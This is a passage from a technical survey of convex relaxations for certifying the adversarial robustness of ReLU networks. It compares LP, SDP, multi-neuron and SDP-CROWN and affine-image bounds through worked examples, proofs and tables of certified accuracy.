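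Their experiments suggest that getting closer to the barrier improves the bounds only modestly. On the adversarially trained network mentioned earlier, replacing a fast dual method with the best LP lowered the upper bound on the error under attack by about 10 percentage points, which left most of the gap to the exact solver's upper bound. They also used ten MNIST images to estimate the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. For ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, the smallest successful attacks were 1.5 to 5 times the size of the largest perturbation the LP could certify as safe.

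Salman and colleagues attribute part of the looseness of linear programming relaxations to relaxing each layer over a box, which ignores correlations between the layer's pre-activations. They name the SDP as one way to overcome this limit on tightness because it accounts for interactions within a layer.

### When every interval is symmetric

Both pre-activation intervals in the two-neuron network are symmetric around zero. In any network with one hidden layer where every pre-activation interval has this symmetry, the basic SDP is at least as tight as the triangle LP for every margin.

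To prove this, let input i have midpoint mᵢ and half-width hᵢ. The SDP confines **xᵢ** to a ball of radius hᵢ around mᵢ**e**. The pre-activation vector of neuron j is

**sⱼ** = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ**xᵢ** + bⱼ**e**.

By the triangle inequality, this vector lies within Σᵢ |Wⱼᵢ|hᵢ of the point (Σᵢ Wⱼᵢmᵢ + bⱼ)**e**. Interval arithmetic produces exactly the same two numbers as the half-width and midpoint of the neuron's interval. If the interval runs from −uⱼ to uⱼ, its midpoint is zero, so ‖**sⱼ**‖ ≤ uⱼ. The single-neuron formula then gives

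zⱼ ≤ ½(sⱼ + ‖**sⱼ**‖) ≤ ½(sⱼ + uⱼ),

which is the chord from −uⱼ to uⱼ. The SDP also contains zⱼ ≥ 0 and zⱼ ≥ sⱼ and implies the bounds on the inputs. The first row of any feasible P thus satisfies every constraint of the LP, and the SDP's maximum cannot be higher.

The condition requires every neuron to be exactly at its switching point at the unperturbed input, as in Raghunathan and colleagues' theoretical comparison. A trained network with hundreds of neurons will not meet this condition at a real image.

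### When the intervals are not symmetric

By the single-neuron calculation, the SDP's upper limit on an activation exceeds the LP's by at most m²/(4h) for an unstable neuron and h²/(4|m|) for a stable one, where m is the midpoint of the neuron's interval and h is its half-width. On one hidden layer, the SDP's bound on the margin therefore exceeds the LP's by at most the sum of these differences over neurons with positive weight in the margin, each multiplied by that weight. The other neurons add nothing to the sum because the margin is largest when their activations are at the lower edge, max(s, 0), which both relaxations contain.

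Coupling works in the other direction, and adding a bias b to both neurons of the example shows the two effects competing. Each interval now runs from b − 2ε to b + 2ε, and for b between −2ε and 2ε the LP bound is 3ε + 1.5b. For the SDP, the parallelogram identity applies with **x₁** + b**e** in place of **x₁**. If b ≥ −ε, the SDP bound is

ε + b + √(ε² + (ε + b)²),

and if b ≤ −ε, it is ε²/|b|. In multiples of ε, this gives:

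| Bias b | Interval of each neuron | True maximum | LP | SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | −3.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| −1 | −3 to 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 to 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.41 |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 6 | 6 | 6.16 |

The SDP is tighter than the LP for biases between about −1.58ε and 1.63ε, which is most of the range in which the neurons can switch. This holds even though b = 0 is the only bias at which neither neuron has any loss. At b = −ε, the SDP bound equals the true maximum. Outside the interval, the neurons are nearly stable, so the LP has little error for coupling to remove, and the loss per neuron outweighs the benefit of coupling.

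The example has only two neurons, and both have the same bias. In a real layer, some neurons are close to switching and others are far from it, so the same margin includes both gains and losses. The midpoints alone therefore do not determine which relaxation is tighter.

### Joint polytopes for groups of neurons

Relaxing several ReLUs of a layer together can get past the single-neuron barrier without a matrix constraint. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues do this using only linear inequalities in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. They call the framework k-ReLU, and the verifier built on it is called kPoly.

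*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains that a group of k neurons has 2ᵏ on/off patterns. Within each pattern, every activation is a linear function of its pre-activation, so the permitted combinations of pre-activations and activations form a polytope. The group's relaxation is the convex hull of these 2ᵏ polytopes. A layer of n neurons is split into n/k disjoint groups. Treating the whole layer as one group would give its tightest relaxation but require up to 2ⁿ polytopes. PRIMA, a later method by Müller and colleagues, also relaxes groups of neurons jointly, but approximates the hulls to save computation.

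In the two-neuron network, putting both neurons in one group is enough to make the bound exact. Their joint hull satisfies z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2ε because every real input does. The hull must be built over the pairs (s₁, s₂) that real inputs produce, which fill the diamond |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 2ε. This diamond has half the area of the square given by the two intervals. Over the square, every value of s₁ could occur with every value of s₂, so the joint hull would be the product of two triangles and the bound would return to 3ε. The gain therefore comes from the dependence between the pre-activations, which grouping the neurons makes it possible to use.

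The choice of groups matters too. Add two neurons to the example, z₃ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and z₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and let the margin be the sum of all four activations. This sum equals |s₁| + |s₂|, so its true maximum is still 2ε. The triangle LP gives 4ε, at the input zero, where each neuron may have activation ε. If we group z₁ with z₂ and z₃ with z₄, the hulls imply

z₁ + z₂ ≤ ε + x₁ and z₃ + z₄ ≤ ε − x₁,

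which add up to the exact bound. If we instead group z₁ with z₃ and z₂ with z₄, each group depends on only one pre-activation. The hulls then still allow all four neurons to have activation ε at the input zero, and the bound stays at 4ε.

The basic SDP needs no choice of groups. In the four-neuron network, **s₁** and −**s₁** have the same length and opposite projections, and so do **s₂** and −**s₂**, so the four limits add up to ‖**s₁**‖ + ‖**s₂**‖. The parallelogram identity again limits this sum to 2√2ε, or about 2.83ε, which is between the bounds from a good grouping and a bad one.

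With several layers, even the best joint polytope can fail. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The smallest value over real inputs is 1. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both reachable, however, so any convex relaxation of the first layer must also allow their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0. If the negative of this quantity is the wrong-class margin, the true maximum is −1, but a method that relaxes one layer at a time cannot return a bound below 0. The input is safe, yet such a method cannot certify it, however many neurons it puts in a group. Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, and that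 relaxing any fixed number of adjacent layers together does not remove the problem.

### All the inputs of one neuron

Another linear method does not group neurons at all. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* relaxes one neuron at a time but uses its individual inputs, where the triangle uses only their weighted sum. For z₁ in the two-neuron network, the convex hull over the box of inputs has two upper faces:

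z₁ ≤ ε + x₁ and z₁ ≤ ε + x₂.

The output z₁ satisfies z₁ ≤ ε + x₁ and z₁ ≤ ε + x₂. The second inequality holds because x₁ ≤ ε, so the pre-activation is at most ε + x₂, which is never negative. The triangle relaxation includes only the average of the two inequalities, which is its chord. For z₂, the corresponding inequalities are z₂ ≤ ε + x₁ and z₂ ≤ ε − x₂. Adding z₁ ≤ ε + x₂ and z₂ ≤ ε − x₂ gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2ε, which is the true maximum.

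This result qualifies Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation of the LP's error. They point out that, at a fixed input, the LP's feasible set is a product of one interval per neuron. The relaxation with these faces has the same product form, yet it is exact on their example and tighter than the SDP. The LP is not exact there because its intervals depend only on the sums s₁ and s₂, not on the separate inputs.

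In the four-neuron network, the new inequalities limit each activation to ε at the input zero, just as the chords do. The bound therefore remains 4ε, compared with 2.83ε for the SDP. Each relaxation is tighter than the other in some cases.

A neuron with d inputs can have up to ⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉) upper faces, which is about 1.8 million for 20 inputs. The linear-programming version of the method, OptC2V, therefore adds inequalities only as needed. It solves the triangle LP, finds the most violated inequality for each neuron, adds it and solves again, for three rounds. Finding the most violated inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

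### Affine-image propagation

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an SDP and then removes the matrix constraint. A layer's pre-activations form an affine image of its inputs, the set of all Wx + b. Fast linear verifiers enclose this set in a box, and the earlier SDP-CROWN method also encloses it in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. Such an ellipsoid can be far too wide in directions where the true set is narrow. The new method keeps the affine image itself, which preserves the dependence between neurons that the weights create.

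Chiu and colleagues write the ReLU as ½(s + |s|) and introduce a variable r for |s|. Linear constraints on r reproduce the triangle exactly. They then add r² ≤ s², which makes the description of the ReLU exact, and relax s² using a matrix of products of the inputs. For a single hidden layer, this has the same effect as the basic SDP's product constraint, because the SDP's limit on an activation depends only on the projection and length of **s**. The triangle is redundant when r² ≤ s² holds exactly but not after the relaxation, so they keep it. Their SDP is therefore never looser than the triangle with the same activation bounds, a guarantee that the basic SDP lacks.

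The next step is to take the dual, whose solutions are linear bounds on the layer's output. The dual assigns a weight λⱼ ≥ 0 to each neuron's quadratic constraint. When each input varies by ε, it needs numbers σᵢ, one per input, for which the matrix

diag(σ) − ε²Wᵀdiag(λ)W

is positive semidefinite. Larger σᵢ make the bound worse. Checking this condition exactly is too expensive for a large layer, so the method replaces it with a stronger condition that is easy to check. Each σᵢ must be at least as large as the i-th diagonal entry of ε²Wᵀdiag(λ)W plus the absolute values of the other entries in the row, up to a rescaling that the method also optimises. This is a form of diagonal dominance, and it guarantees positive semidefiniteness. Every choice of weights that meets the condition gives a valid bound, so the method can improve them by gradient steps and stop at any time. Setting all λⱼ to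 zero gives back the linear bounds of the triangle.

Chiu and colleagues designed the method mainly for Euclidean perturbations, but they also derive a version for the maximum norm. In the two-neuron network with equal weights λ, the matrix WᵀW has no off-diagonal entries, so diagonal dominance costs nothing and the bound is (1 + √2)ε, the same as the SDP's. The four-neuron network works out the same way. The bounds on the two networks, in multiples of ε, are:

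| Relaxation | Two neurons | Four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 | 2 |
| Triangle LP | 3 | 4 |
| Hull over all inputs of each neuron | 2 | 4 |
| Joint hulls of two neurons | 2 | 2 or 4, depending on the groups |
| Basic SDP | 2.41 | 2.83 |
| Affine image with diagonal dominance | 2.41 | 2.83 |

The replacement can lose tightness when the off-diagonal entries have mixed or negative signs, because it uses only their absolute values. For example, consider a network with three inputs between −ε and ε, three neurons with pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁, and a margin equal to the sum of the activations. The true maximum is 2ε, the basic SDP gives about 2.60ε and the LP gives 3ε. Here WᵀW has 2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, so its largest eigenvalue is 3, but the absolute values in each row add up to 4. With only the affine image and the triangle, the method returns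 3ε, the same as the LP. It can also use an ellipsoid that encloses the pre-activations, in this case a sphere of radius 3ε, which brings the bound back to 2.60ε.

Convolutional layers suit the method better than dense ones. Two inputs produce a nonzero off-diagonal entry only if some convolution window contains both. With k-by-k windows, each pixel interacts with at most a (2k − 1)-by-(2k − 1) neighborhood in each input channel. Each row therefore has few nonzero entries to add up, and a graphics processor can compute them without storing the full matrix.

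## How the advantage grows with the number of neurons and inputs

On the two-neuron network, the LP bound is 1.5 times the true maximum, and the SDP bound is about 1.2 times the true maximum. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for a hidden layer with random weights, the ratio of the LP bound to the SDP bound grows roughly with the square root of the layer's size.

### The random-weights theorem

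The network has d inputs, each between −1 and 1, and one hidden layer of m neurons without biases. Independent coin tosses set each weight to +1 or −1. The margin is the sum of all m activations. The theorem has two halves:

- The LP value is at least md/2.
- The SDP value is at most γ(m√d + d√m), with probability at least 1 − exp(−(m + d)). The constant γ does not depend on m or d.

Up to a constant, the LP bound is therefore at least √(md)/(√m + √d) times the SDP bound. This factor lies between ½√min(m, d) and √min(m, d), so the guaranteed gap grows without limit only if the number of neurons and the number of inputs both do.

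### Why the LP value is at least md/2

Each row of W has d entries of ±1, so each pre-activation s ranges from −d to d. The chord is z ≤ ½(s + d). At the input x = 0, every pre-activation and true activation is 0, but the chord allows each activation to be as large as d/2. The triangle LP limits each neuron separately, so all m neurons can reach d/2 at once, and the margin is md/2. This argument works for every matrix of signs.

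The chord is high at zero because its right endpoint is at s = d. A neuron reaches that value only if all d input coordinates match the signs of its row. An input vector that matches one row will match about half the signs in any other row, so the other neurons have pre-activations of size about √d. The LP sets every chord as if each neuron could come close to d regardless of the other neurons' values.

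### Why the SDP value is smaller

The second half rests on a lemma that holds for any weights W and any output weights c, as long as the inputs lie between −1 and 1:

f_SDP ≤ √d · ‖W‖ · ‖c‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can scale a vector's length, and ‖c‖ is the Euclidean length of c.

Let T be the sum of the entries P[zᵢ²], which is the total squared length of the activation vectors. The rows and columns of P that belong to the constant 1 and the activations form a positive semidefinite block. By the Schur complement, a standard test for such blocks, the matrix P[zzᵀ] − P[z]P[z]ᵀ is then positive semidefinite too. Its trace cannot be negative, so the squares of the numbers P[zᵢ] add up to at most T. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality now bounds the margin:

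Σᵢ cᵢP[zᵢ] ≤ ‖c‖√T.

Summing the ReLU equality P[zᵢ²] = Σⱼ WᵢⱼP[xⱼzᵢ] over all neurons gives T = tr(W P[xzᵀ]), where P[xzᵀ] is the block of products between inputs and activations. Hölder's inequality for matrices bounds this trace by ‖W‖ times the sum of the singular values of P[xzᵀ]. The entries of that block are inner products of input vectors with activation vectors, so its singular values add up to at most √(Σⱼ P[xⱼ²]) · √T.

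The input bounds give P[xⱼ²] ≤ 1 for each of the d inputs. Together these steps yield

T ≤ ‖W‖ · √d · √T,

so √T ≤ √d · ‖W‖, which proves the lemma.

For the random network, ‖c‖ = √m. A standard result on random matrices bounds ‖W‖ by a constant times √m + √d, with the probability stated in the theorem. The product √d · (√m + √d) · √m equals m√d + d√m.

### Four hundred neurons and four hundred inputs

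With m = d = 400, the LP value is at least 80,000. The largest singular value of a random sign matrix of this size is close to √400 + √400 = 40, so by the lemma the SDP value is at most about 20 · 40 · 20 = 16,000.

Both figures can be sharpened. Adding up the chords gives the exact LP value,

md/2 + ½ Σⱼ |Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ|,

where the second term is half the sum of the absolute column sums of W. It adds about 3,200. For the SDP, the single-neuron formula limits each activation to half the sum of its pre-activation's projection and length. The projections contribute the same 3,200, and the lengths contribute at most half the lemma's bound, or 8,000. The SDP value is therefore at most about 11,200. The same two formulas return 3 and 1 + √2 for the two-neuron example with ε = 1.

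Two choices of inputs give lower bounds on the true maximum. If every input is +1 or −1 at random, each pre-activation is a sum of d random signs. Its average absolute value is about 0.8√d, and the average activation is half of that. The average margin is therefore about 0.4m√d, so at least one choice of inputs has a margin that large. If each input is instead the sign of its column sum, the pre-activations add up to about 0.8d√m, and the activations add up to at least as much because ReLU(s) ≥ s. The true maximum is at least the larger of these two values, which is at least a fixed fraction of m√d + d√m.

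The true maximum and the SDP bound therefore grow at the same rate, while the LP bound grows faster. The table gives typical values for square weight matrices. Its second column includes the second input's full margin, with negative pre-activations contributing zero.

| Neurons and inputs | True maximum, at least | SDP, at most | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 920 | 1,400 | 5,400 |
| 400 | 7,350 | 11,200 | 83,200 |
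| 1,600 | 58,800 | 89,500 | 1,306,000 |

The SDP bound is at most about 1.5 times the true maximum at every size. The LP bound is at least 3.9 times the true maximum with 100 neurons and inputs, 7.4 times with 400, and 14.6 times with 1,600.

### Where the theorem does not apply

The lemma's bound can also be proved without an SDP. The ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so moving the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most ‖c‖ · ‖W‖ · r. The margin is 0 at x = 0, and the corners of the box are √d away, so the margin is at most ‖c‖ · ‖W‖ · √d anywhere in the box. This is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and it equals the lemma's bound. On a wide enough random layer, even this simple bound is tighter than the LP's, so the theorem reflects the weakness of the triangle LP as much as the strength of the SDP.

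The SDP's guaranteed advantage depends on how much the rows of W differ in direction, and trained weights may not have the variety that random signs ensure. In the extreme case where all m rows are identical, the input that matches the common row gives a true margin of md. The LP value is also md, so the LP is exact and the SDP cannot improve on it. The lemma gives no better bound either, because ‖W‖ rises to √(md).

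The advantage also depends on the output weights. If they are all −1, the true maximum is 0, at x = 0, and both relaxations return it. The weights usually have both signs when the objective is the difference between two class scores.

The theorem also depends on centring the box at zero, where every neuron is at its switching point. Shrinking the box around zero shrinks all three values in proportion, so the ratios don't change. Around any other input, a small perturbation leaves many neurons stable. Suppose the unperturbed input is a vector of 400 random signs. Its pre-activations have a typical size of 20, and a perturbation of ε can move each by at most 400ε. About two thirds of the neurons can switch at ε = 0.05, but only about a fifth can at ε = 0.0125, and the LP is exact on all the others.

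Finally, the theorem covers a single hidden layer. It gives no guarantee for deeper networks, where the SDP accumulates errors of its own.

### A box and a ball

The proof of the lemma uses the input box only to show that the squared lengths of the input vectors sum to at most d. This also holds for a Euclidean ball of radius √d around zero, so the lemma applies to that ball too. If the ball has radius ρ instead, the bound becomes ρ · ‖W‖ · ‖c‖.

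When the inputs are confined to a ball of radius ρ, moving one coordinate farther from the center leaves less room for the others to move. If one coordinate moves by the full ρ, the others cannot move at all. A relaxation that treats each neuron separately does not capture this trade-off, even when it uses the exact range of each pre-activation.

The earlier example of two separate neurons on a disc extends to n neurons, each with its own input, zᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ). Let the margin be the sum of the activations. If each input ranges independently from −ρ to ρ, the true maximum is nρ, and both relaxations give this value. If the inputs are instead confined to a ball of radius ρ, the true maximum is only √n · ρ, reached when every input equals ρ/√n. The triangle LP still bounds each activation by the chord ½(xᵢ + ρ). Since the inputs sum to at most √n · ρ, the LP bound is ½(√n + n)ρ. The SDP limits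 each activation to ½(xᵢ + ‖**xᵢ**‖). The squared lengths ‖**xᵢ**‖² sum to at most ρ², so the lengths sum to at most √n · ρ, and the SDP bound is exactly the true maximum, √n · ρ.

With 100 neurons and ρ = 1, the true maximum and the SDP bound are both 10, while the LP bound is 55.

### The semidefinite relaxation inside SDP-CROWN

A full SDP is too slow for most image classifiers. Chiu and colleagues put the limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers and graphics processors, because solution time grows roughly with the cube of the network's size. Their method, SDP-CROWN, uses the SDP only to derive a formula, which it then applies inside a fast linear verifier.

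Such a verifier, CROWN for example, works backwards from the margin. At each layer, it bounds a weighted sum of activations, cᵀReLU(s), from above by a linear function gᵀs plus a constant. It then rewrites this bound in terms of the activations one layer down and repeats the step until it reaches the input. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the linear lower bounds on the ReLUs by gradient steps. All of these methods choose the constant so that the upper bound holds over a box of pre-activations.

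SDP-CROWN looks for a constant that is valid over a ball. Let the pre-activations s lie within a distance ρ of a centre ŝ. Split each one into its positive and negative parts, sᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ, where uᵢ = ReLU(sᵢ) and vᵢ = ReLU(−sᵢ). Both parts are nonnegative and their product is zero, so the ball becomes

Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) − 2 Σᵢ ŝᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ ρ² − ‖ŝ‖².

The relaxation replaces uᵢ² and vᵢ² with new unknowns Uᵢ and Vᵢ. For each neuron, it takes a 3-by-3 matrix with rows for 1, uᵢ and vᵢ and a zero in place of uᵢvᵢ, and requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite. Only the inequality for the ball links different neurons. No constraint contains a product of variables from two different neurons, so this step does not need one large matrix.

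### One extra number per layer

For given slopes g, the smallest valid constant is the maximum of cᵀReLU(s) − gᵀs over the ball. In terms of the two parts, this quantity is

Σᵢ [(cᵢ − gᵢ)uᵢ + gᵢvᵢ].

To obtain an upper bound, attach a multiplier ½λ, with λ > 0, to the ball inequality. The problem then separates into one small problem per neuron. If uᵢ is the nonzero part, the neuron contributes (cᵢ − gᵢ + λŝᵢ)uᵢ − ½λuᵢ², a parabola with an explicit maximum. If vᵢ is the nonzero part, the bracket is gᵢ − λŝᵢ instead. Taking the better case for each neuron gives

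cᵀReLU(s) ≤ gᵀs + ½λ(ρ² − ‖ŝ‖²) + (1/2λ) Σᵢ ψᵢ²,

where ψᵢ is the largest of cᵢ − gᵢ + λŝᵢ, gᵢ − λŝᵢ and 0.

Chiu and colleagues derive this formula as the dual of the semidefinite relaxation. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune λ and the slopes together by gradient steps and stop at any time. This adds one variable per layer, whereas a full SDP has on the order of n² variables for a layer of n neurons.

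If the ball's centre is zero, the best λ reduces the constant to ρ times the Euclidean length of ψ. With the same slopes, the constant for the enclosing box is ρ times the sum of the entries of ψ. The sum is at most √n times the length, with equality only when all n entries are equal. If one output weight is much larger than the others, the two constants are almost the same. Chiu and colleagues also prove that, for a zero centre, no smaller constant is valid for the given slopes.

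In the example with 100 separate neurons, every slope and every ψᵢ is ½. The constant falls from 50 to 5, which is the full factor of √100 = 10. The linear part adds up to 5 in both cases, so the whole bound falls from 55 to 10.

When the centre is not zero, the formula can be looser than the triangle. For example, a single neuron whose pre-activation ranges from 0 to 2 is always active, so the line z = s needs no added constant, but the formula adds ¼. The basic SDP loses tightness on stable neurons in the same way. An extension of the method adds the triangle's upper edge to the relaxation, which requires one more multiplier per neuron.

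### Balls for the deeper layers

The formula needs a ball for every layer. The ball's centre is the layer's pre-activation vector at the unperturbed input, and its radius is ρ times the product of the largest singular value of each weight matrix up to that layer. The paper instead writes the centre as a product of weight matrices applied to the input, without the ReLUs. A ball around that point may miss reachable values when some pre-activations are negative.

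A worked example in the paper amounts to maximising |x₁ − x₂| over the disc of radius 1 around (1, 1). The second hidden layer has the pre-activations x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Interval arithmetic places both between −2 and 2, and with these intervals linear bound propagation returns 2. SDP-CROWN returns √2, the true maximum. The difference is entirely due to the loose intervals. Every first-layer neuron is active on this disc, so a linear bound on each second-layer pre-activation gives the exact range from −√2 to √2. With that range, linear bound propagation also returns √2.

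### Tests on networks with small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on nine classifiers, three for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They used the first 200 test images and one graphics processor. The table shows certified accuracy for six of the networks, with the average time per image in brackets. The attack column gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly under a gradient-based attack, which is an upper bound on certified accuracy. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes and branch-and-bound, the latter limited to 300 seconds, to the linear method. The Lipschitz column uses only the product of the layers' largest singular values.

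| Network | Neurons | ρ | Attack | Lipschitz | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 29% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 41% (173 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 77.5% | 0% (17 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 81.5% (12 s) |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 77% | 0% (66 s) | 0% (309 s) | 79.5% (88 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47% | 36.5% | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 35.5% (96 s) | 42.5% (10 s) |
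| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 33% | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% (290 s) | 49.5% (16 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 6% (286 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |

On the largest network, which has 2.47 million weights and biases, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of the images in just over a minute each, while the linear methods certified almost none.

These networks suit the method because Chiu and colleagues retrained all of them with a penalty on the singular values of the weight matrices, which keeps the propagated balls small. The same training strengthens the plain Lipschitz bound, which certified at least 12 percentage points more than α-CROWN on all nine networks. SDP-CROWN certified only 2.5 to 4 points more than the Lipschitz bound on the two MNIST convolutional networks. On the larger CIFAR-10 networks it certified at least 16 points more, which is better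 evidence for the formula itself.

The fully connected network is small enough for slower methods, and it gives the most direct comparison of linear and semidefinite relaxations in these tests. An LP certified 9% of the images, using the best activation bounds that repeated LPs could find. With the same bounds, Chiu and Zhang's semidefinite method from *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) certified 53%, one point below the attack limit, and took about 18 minutes per image. Part of the 53% may be due to the method's restriction on the rank of P, which makes it at least as tight as the ordinary SDP. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% on the same network, which shows how much certified accuracy its fast formula can lose.

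### Networks without the penalty

The later work on affine images by Chiu and colleagues tests SDP-CROWN on five convolutional networks trained without a penalty on singular values. The products of their layers' largest singular values lie between 325 and 1,132, compared with 0.79 to 5.13 for the nine earlier networks. The plain Lipschitz bound certified no images at all. Certified accuracy for the other methods was:

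| Network and training | ρ | Attack | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |
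| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% |

BICCOS is another verifier that combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and cutting planes. On CNN-A-Adv it certified more images than SDP-CROWN, but it took about 123 seconds per image, compared with 8 for SDP-CROWN.

SDP-CROWN is weaker here partly because it uses balls and axis-aligned ellipsoids, which fit the tilted sets of pre-activations poorly. For instance, the matrix with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) maps the unit disc to an ellipse with half-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62. The smallest disc containing that ellipse is 2.6 times as wide as the ellipse in its narrow direction. Each further layer multiplies the radius again.

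The other cause is the slopes, which SDP-CROWN takes from α-CROWN, where they are chosen for a box. SDP-CROWN improves only the constant. For the networks without the penalty, letting the slopes vary tightened the average bounds. Keeping the affine image of the previous layer and tuning the scaling in the diagonal-dominance condition each tightened them further. For the networks with small Lipschitz constants, these variants gave almost identical bounds, because the propagated ball was already close to the true set.

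Without splitting, the affine-image method took 4 to 25 seconds per image on the five networks, compared with 7 to 8 seconds for SDP-CROWN. The share of images certified was 17 to 57.5 percentage points higher with the affine-image method than with SDP-CROWN.

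## When the semidefinite bound is exact for one hidden layer

The SDP bound matched the true maximum in a few of the earlier examples: a single neuron with a symmetric interval, separate neurons whose inputs share a ball around zero, and the two-neuron network with a bias of −ε. In most of the others it was higher. Zhang and, later, Azuma and colleagues looked for conditions that guarantee a match for networks with one hidden layer. The valid conditions are narrow, and Zhang's apply to a problem other than the margin problem.

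### Rank one and collinear vectors

The relaxation is exact if and only if it has an optimal solution of rank one. If the SDP's optimal value equals the true maximum, the matrix built from an input that attains that maximum and its activations is a rank-one optimal solution.

The Gram matrix has rank one only if every Gram vector is collinear with **e**. We can test this by comparing each vector's length with the absolute value of its projection onto **e**.

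Zhang proves that we can check for exactness by testing only whether the input vectors are collinear with **e**. If they all are, each pre-activation vector in the first layer has the form s**e**. The constraints then require the activation vector **z** to have a projection z onto **e** of at least max(s, 0) and a squared length of at most sz. If s is negative, sz cannot be positive, so **z** has length zero. If s is zero or positive, then z² ≤ sz, because a vector is at least as long as its projection, and so z ≤ s. Since z is also at least s, **z** = s**e**. In both cases **z** equals ReLU(s)**e**, the real activation. The next layer's inputs are therefore also collinear with **e**, so the same argument applies at any depth. The SDP can overshoot only if some input vector is not collinear with **e**.

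### Why Zhang asks for a unique solution

Two different real inputs, with coordinates xⱼ and xⱼ′, can both attain the true maximum. In that case, we can build new vectors with components ½(xⱼ + xⱼ′) along **e** and ½(xⱼ − xⱼ′) along one perpendicular direction. Zhang shows that the inner products of these vectors are the averages of the corresponding products for the two inputs. The matrix of these inner products is therefore also optimal, but it has rank two, so an interior-point solver, which favours the highest rank, will not return either rank-one solution.

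The two-neuron network with a bias of −ε shows what this does. The neurons are

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − ε) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − ε),

and the margin is their sum. The SDP bound and the true maximum are both ε, and the inputs (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε) attain it. By symmetry, an interior-point solver returns the average of the two solutions, whose first row describes the input (ε, 0). At that input both pre-activations are 0, and so is the margin. The solver finds the right bound but returns an input that is no attack at all.

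Certification needs only the bound, so the optimal solution need not be unique or have rank one, but both properties matter for finding the worst input, which Zhang also wants. The solution is unique and has rank one exactly when every optimal choice of Gram vectors is collinear with **e**.

### Reaching a target output

Zhang starts from the smallest Euclidean distance between the original input x̂ and an adversarial example. The input is safe within any Euclidean ball whose radius is smaller than this distance, so the distance can be used to check safety just as the margin problem can. A relaxation gives a lower bound on this distance, so a larger bound is tighter.

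The SDP for this problem is often loose. To find out why, Zhang studies a more restrictive problem, in which the activations must come close to a chosen target ẑ:

minimise ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖ReLU(Wx) − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ.

Here ρ is a distance between activations, not inputs. For one neuron with weight 1, the SDP minimizes the distance from **x** to x̂**e** over all vectors **x** and activation vectors **z** that satisfy the ReLU constraints, with **z** within ρ of ẑ**e**.

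### Two projections

Zhang solves the one-neuron SDP in two steps. For a fixed **x**, the product constraint confines **z** to a ball, and the linear constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x cut the ball down to a spherical cap. The first step projects the target ẑ**e** onto this cap. If the target lies below the cap, the nearest point is straight above it, at distance max(x, 0) − ẑ. If the target lies above the cap, the nearest point is on the round part, at distance ‖ẑ**e** − ½**x**‖ − ½‖**x**‖. The distance to the cap is always the larger of these two numbers.

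The second step asks which **x** keep that distance within ρ. The flat part of the cap gives x ≤ ẑ + ρ. The round part gives, after doubling,

‖**x** − 2ẑ**e**‖ − ‖**x**‖ ≤ 2ρ.

This inequality compares the distances from **x** to two fixed points, the origin and 2ẑ**e**. Points where the difference between these distances is constant form a hyperbola, or a hyperboloid in higher dimensions. When 0 < ρ < ẑ, the inequality excludes all points inside the branch that curves around the origin. The tip of that branch lies on the line through **e**, at height ẑ − ρ, and the branch widens downwards.

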